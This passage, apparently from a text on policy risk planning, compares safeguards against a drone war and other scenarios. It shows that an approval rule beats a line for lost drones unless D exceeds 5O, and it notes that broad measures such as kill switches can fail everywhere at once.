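| Better cybersecurity | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Someone who considers only the drone story will choose the line for lost drones, but the approval rule reduces the total risk more. The choice also doesn't depend on getting the probabilities exactly right. Let *D* be the chance of a drone war and *O* the chance of the other two combined. The line for lost drones is the better measure only if:

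0.7*D* > 0.6*D* + 0.5*O*

This simplifies to *D* > 5*O*. The drone route would have to be more than five times as likely as the other two together, whereas the government thinks it is twice as likely, so its estimates could be badly wrong without changing the decision. For the same reason, models that give different estimates of a risk can still lead to the same decision.

Broad measures also have drawbacks. An approval rule slows the army's response to a real attack, so a state may refuse to adopt it unless its neighbour does too. If a government relies on the same measure in every scenario, a single failure can leave it unprotected in all of them. For example, a market-wide kill switch could stop many kinds of crash, but it would also attract hackers who want to close the market. A planner should therefore add at least one scenario in which the preferred safeguard fails.
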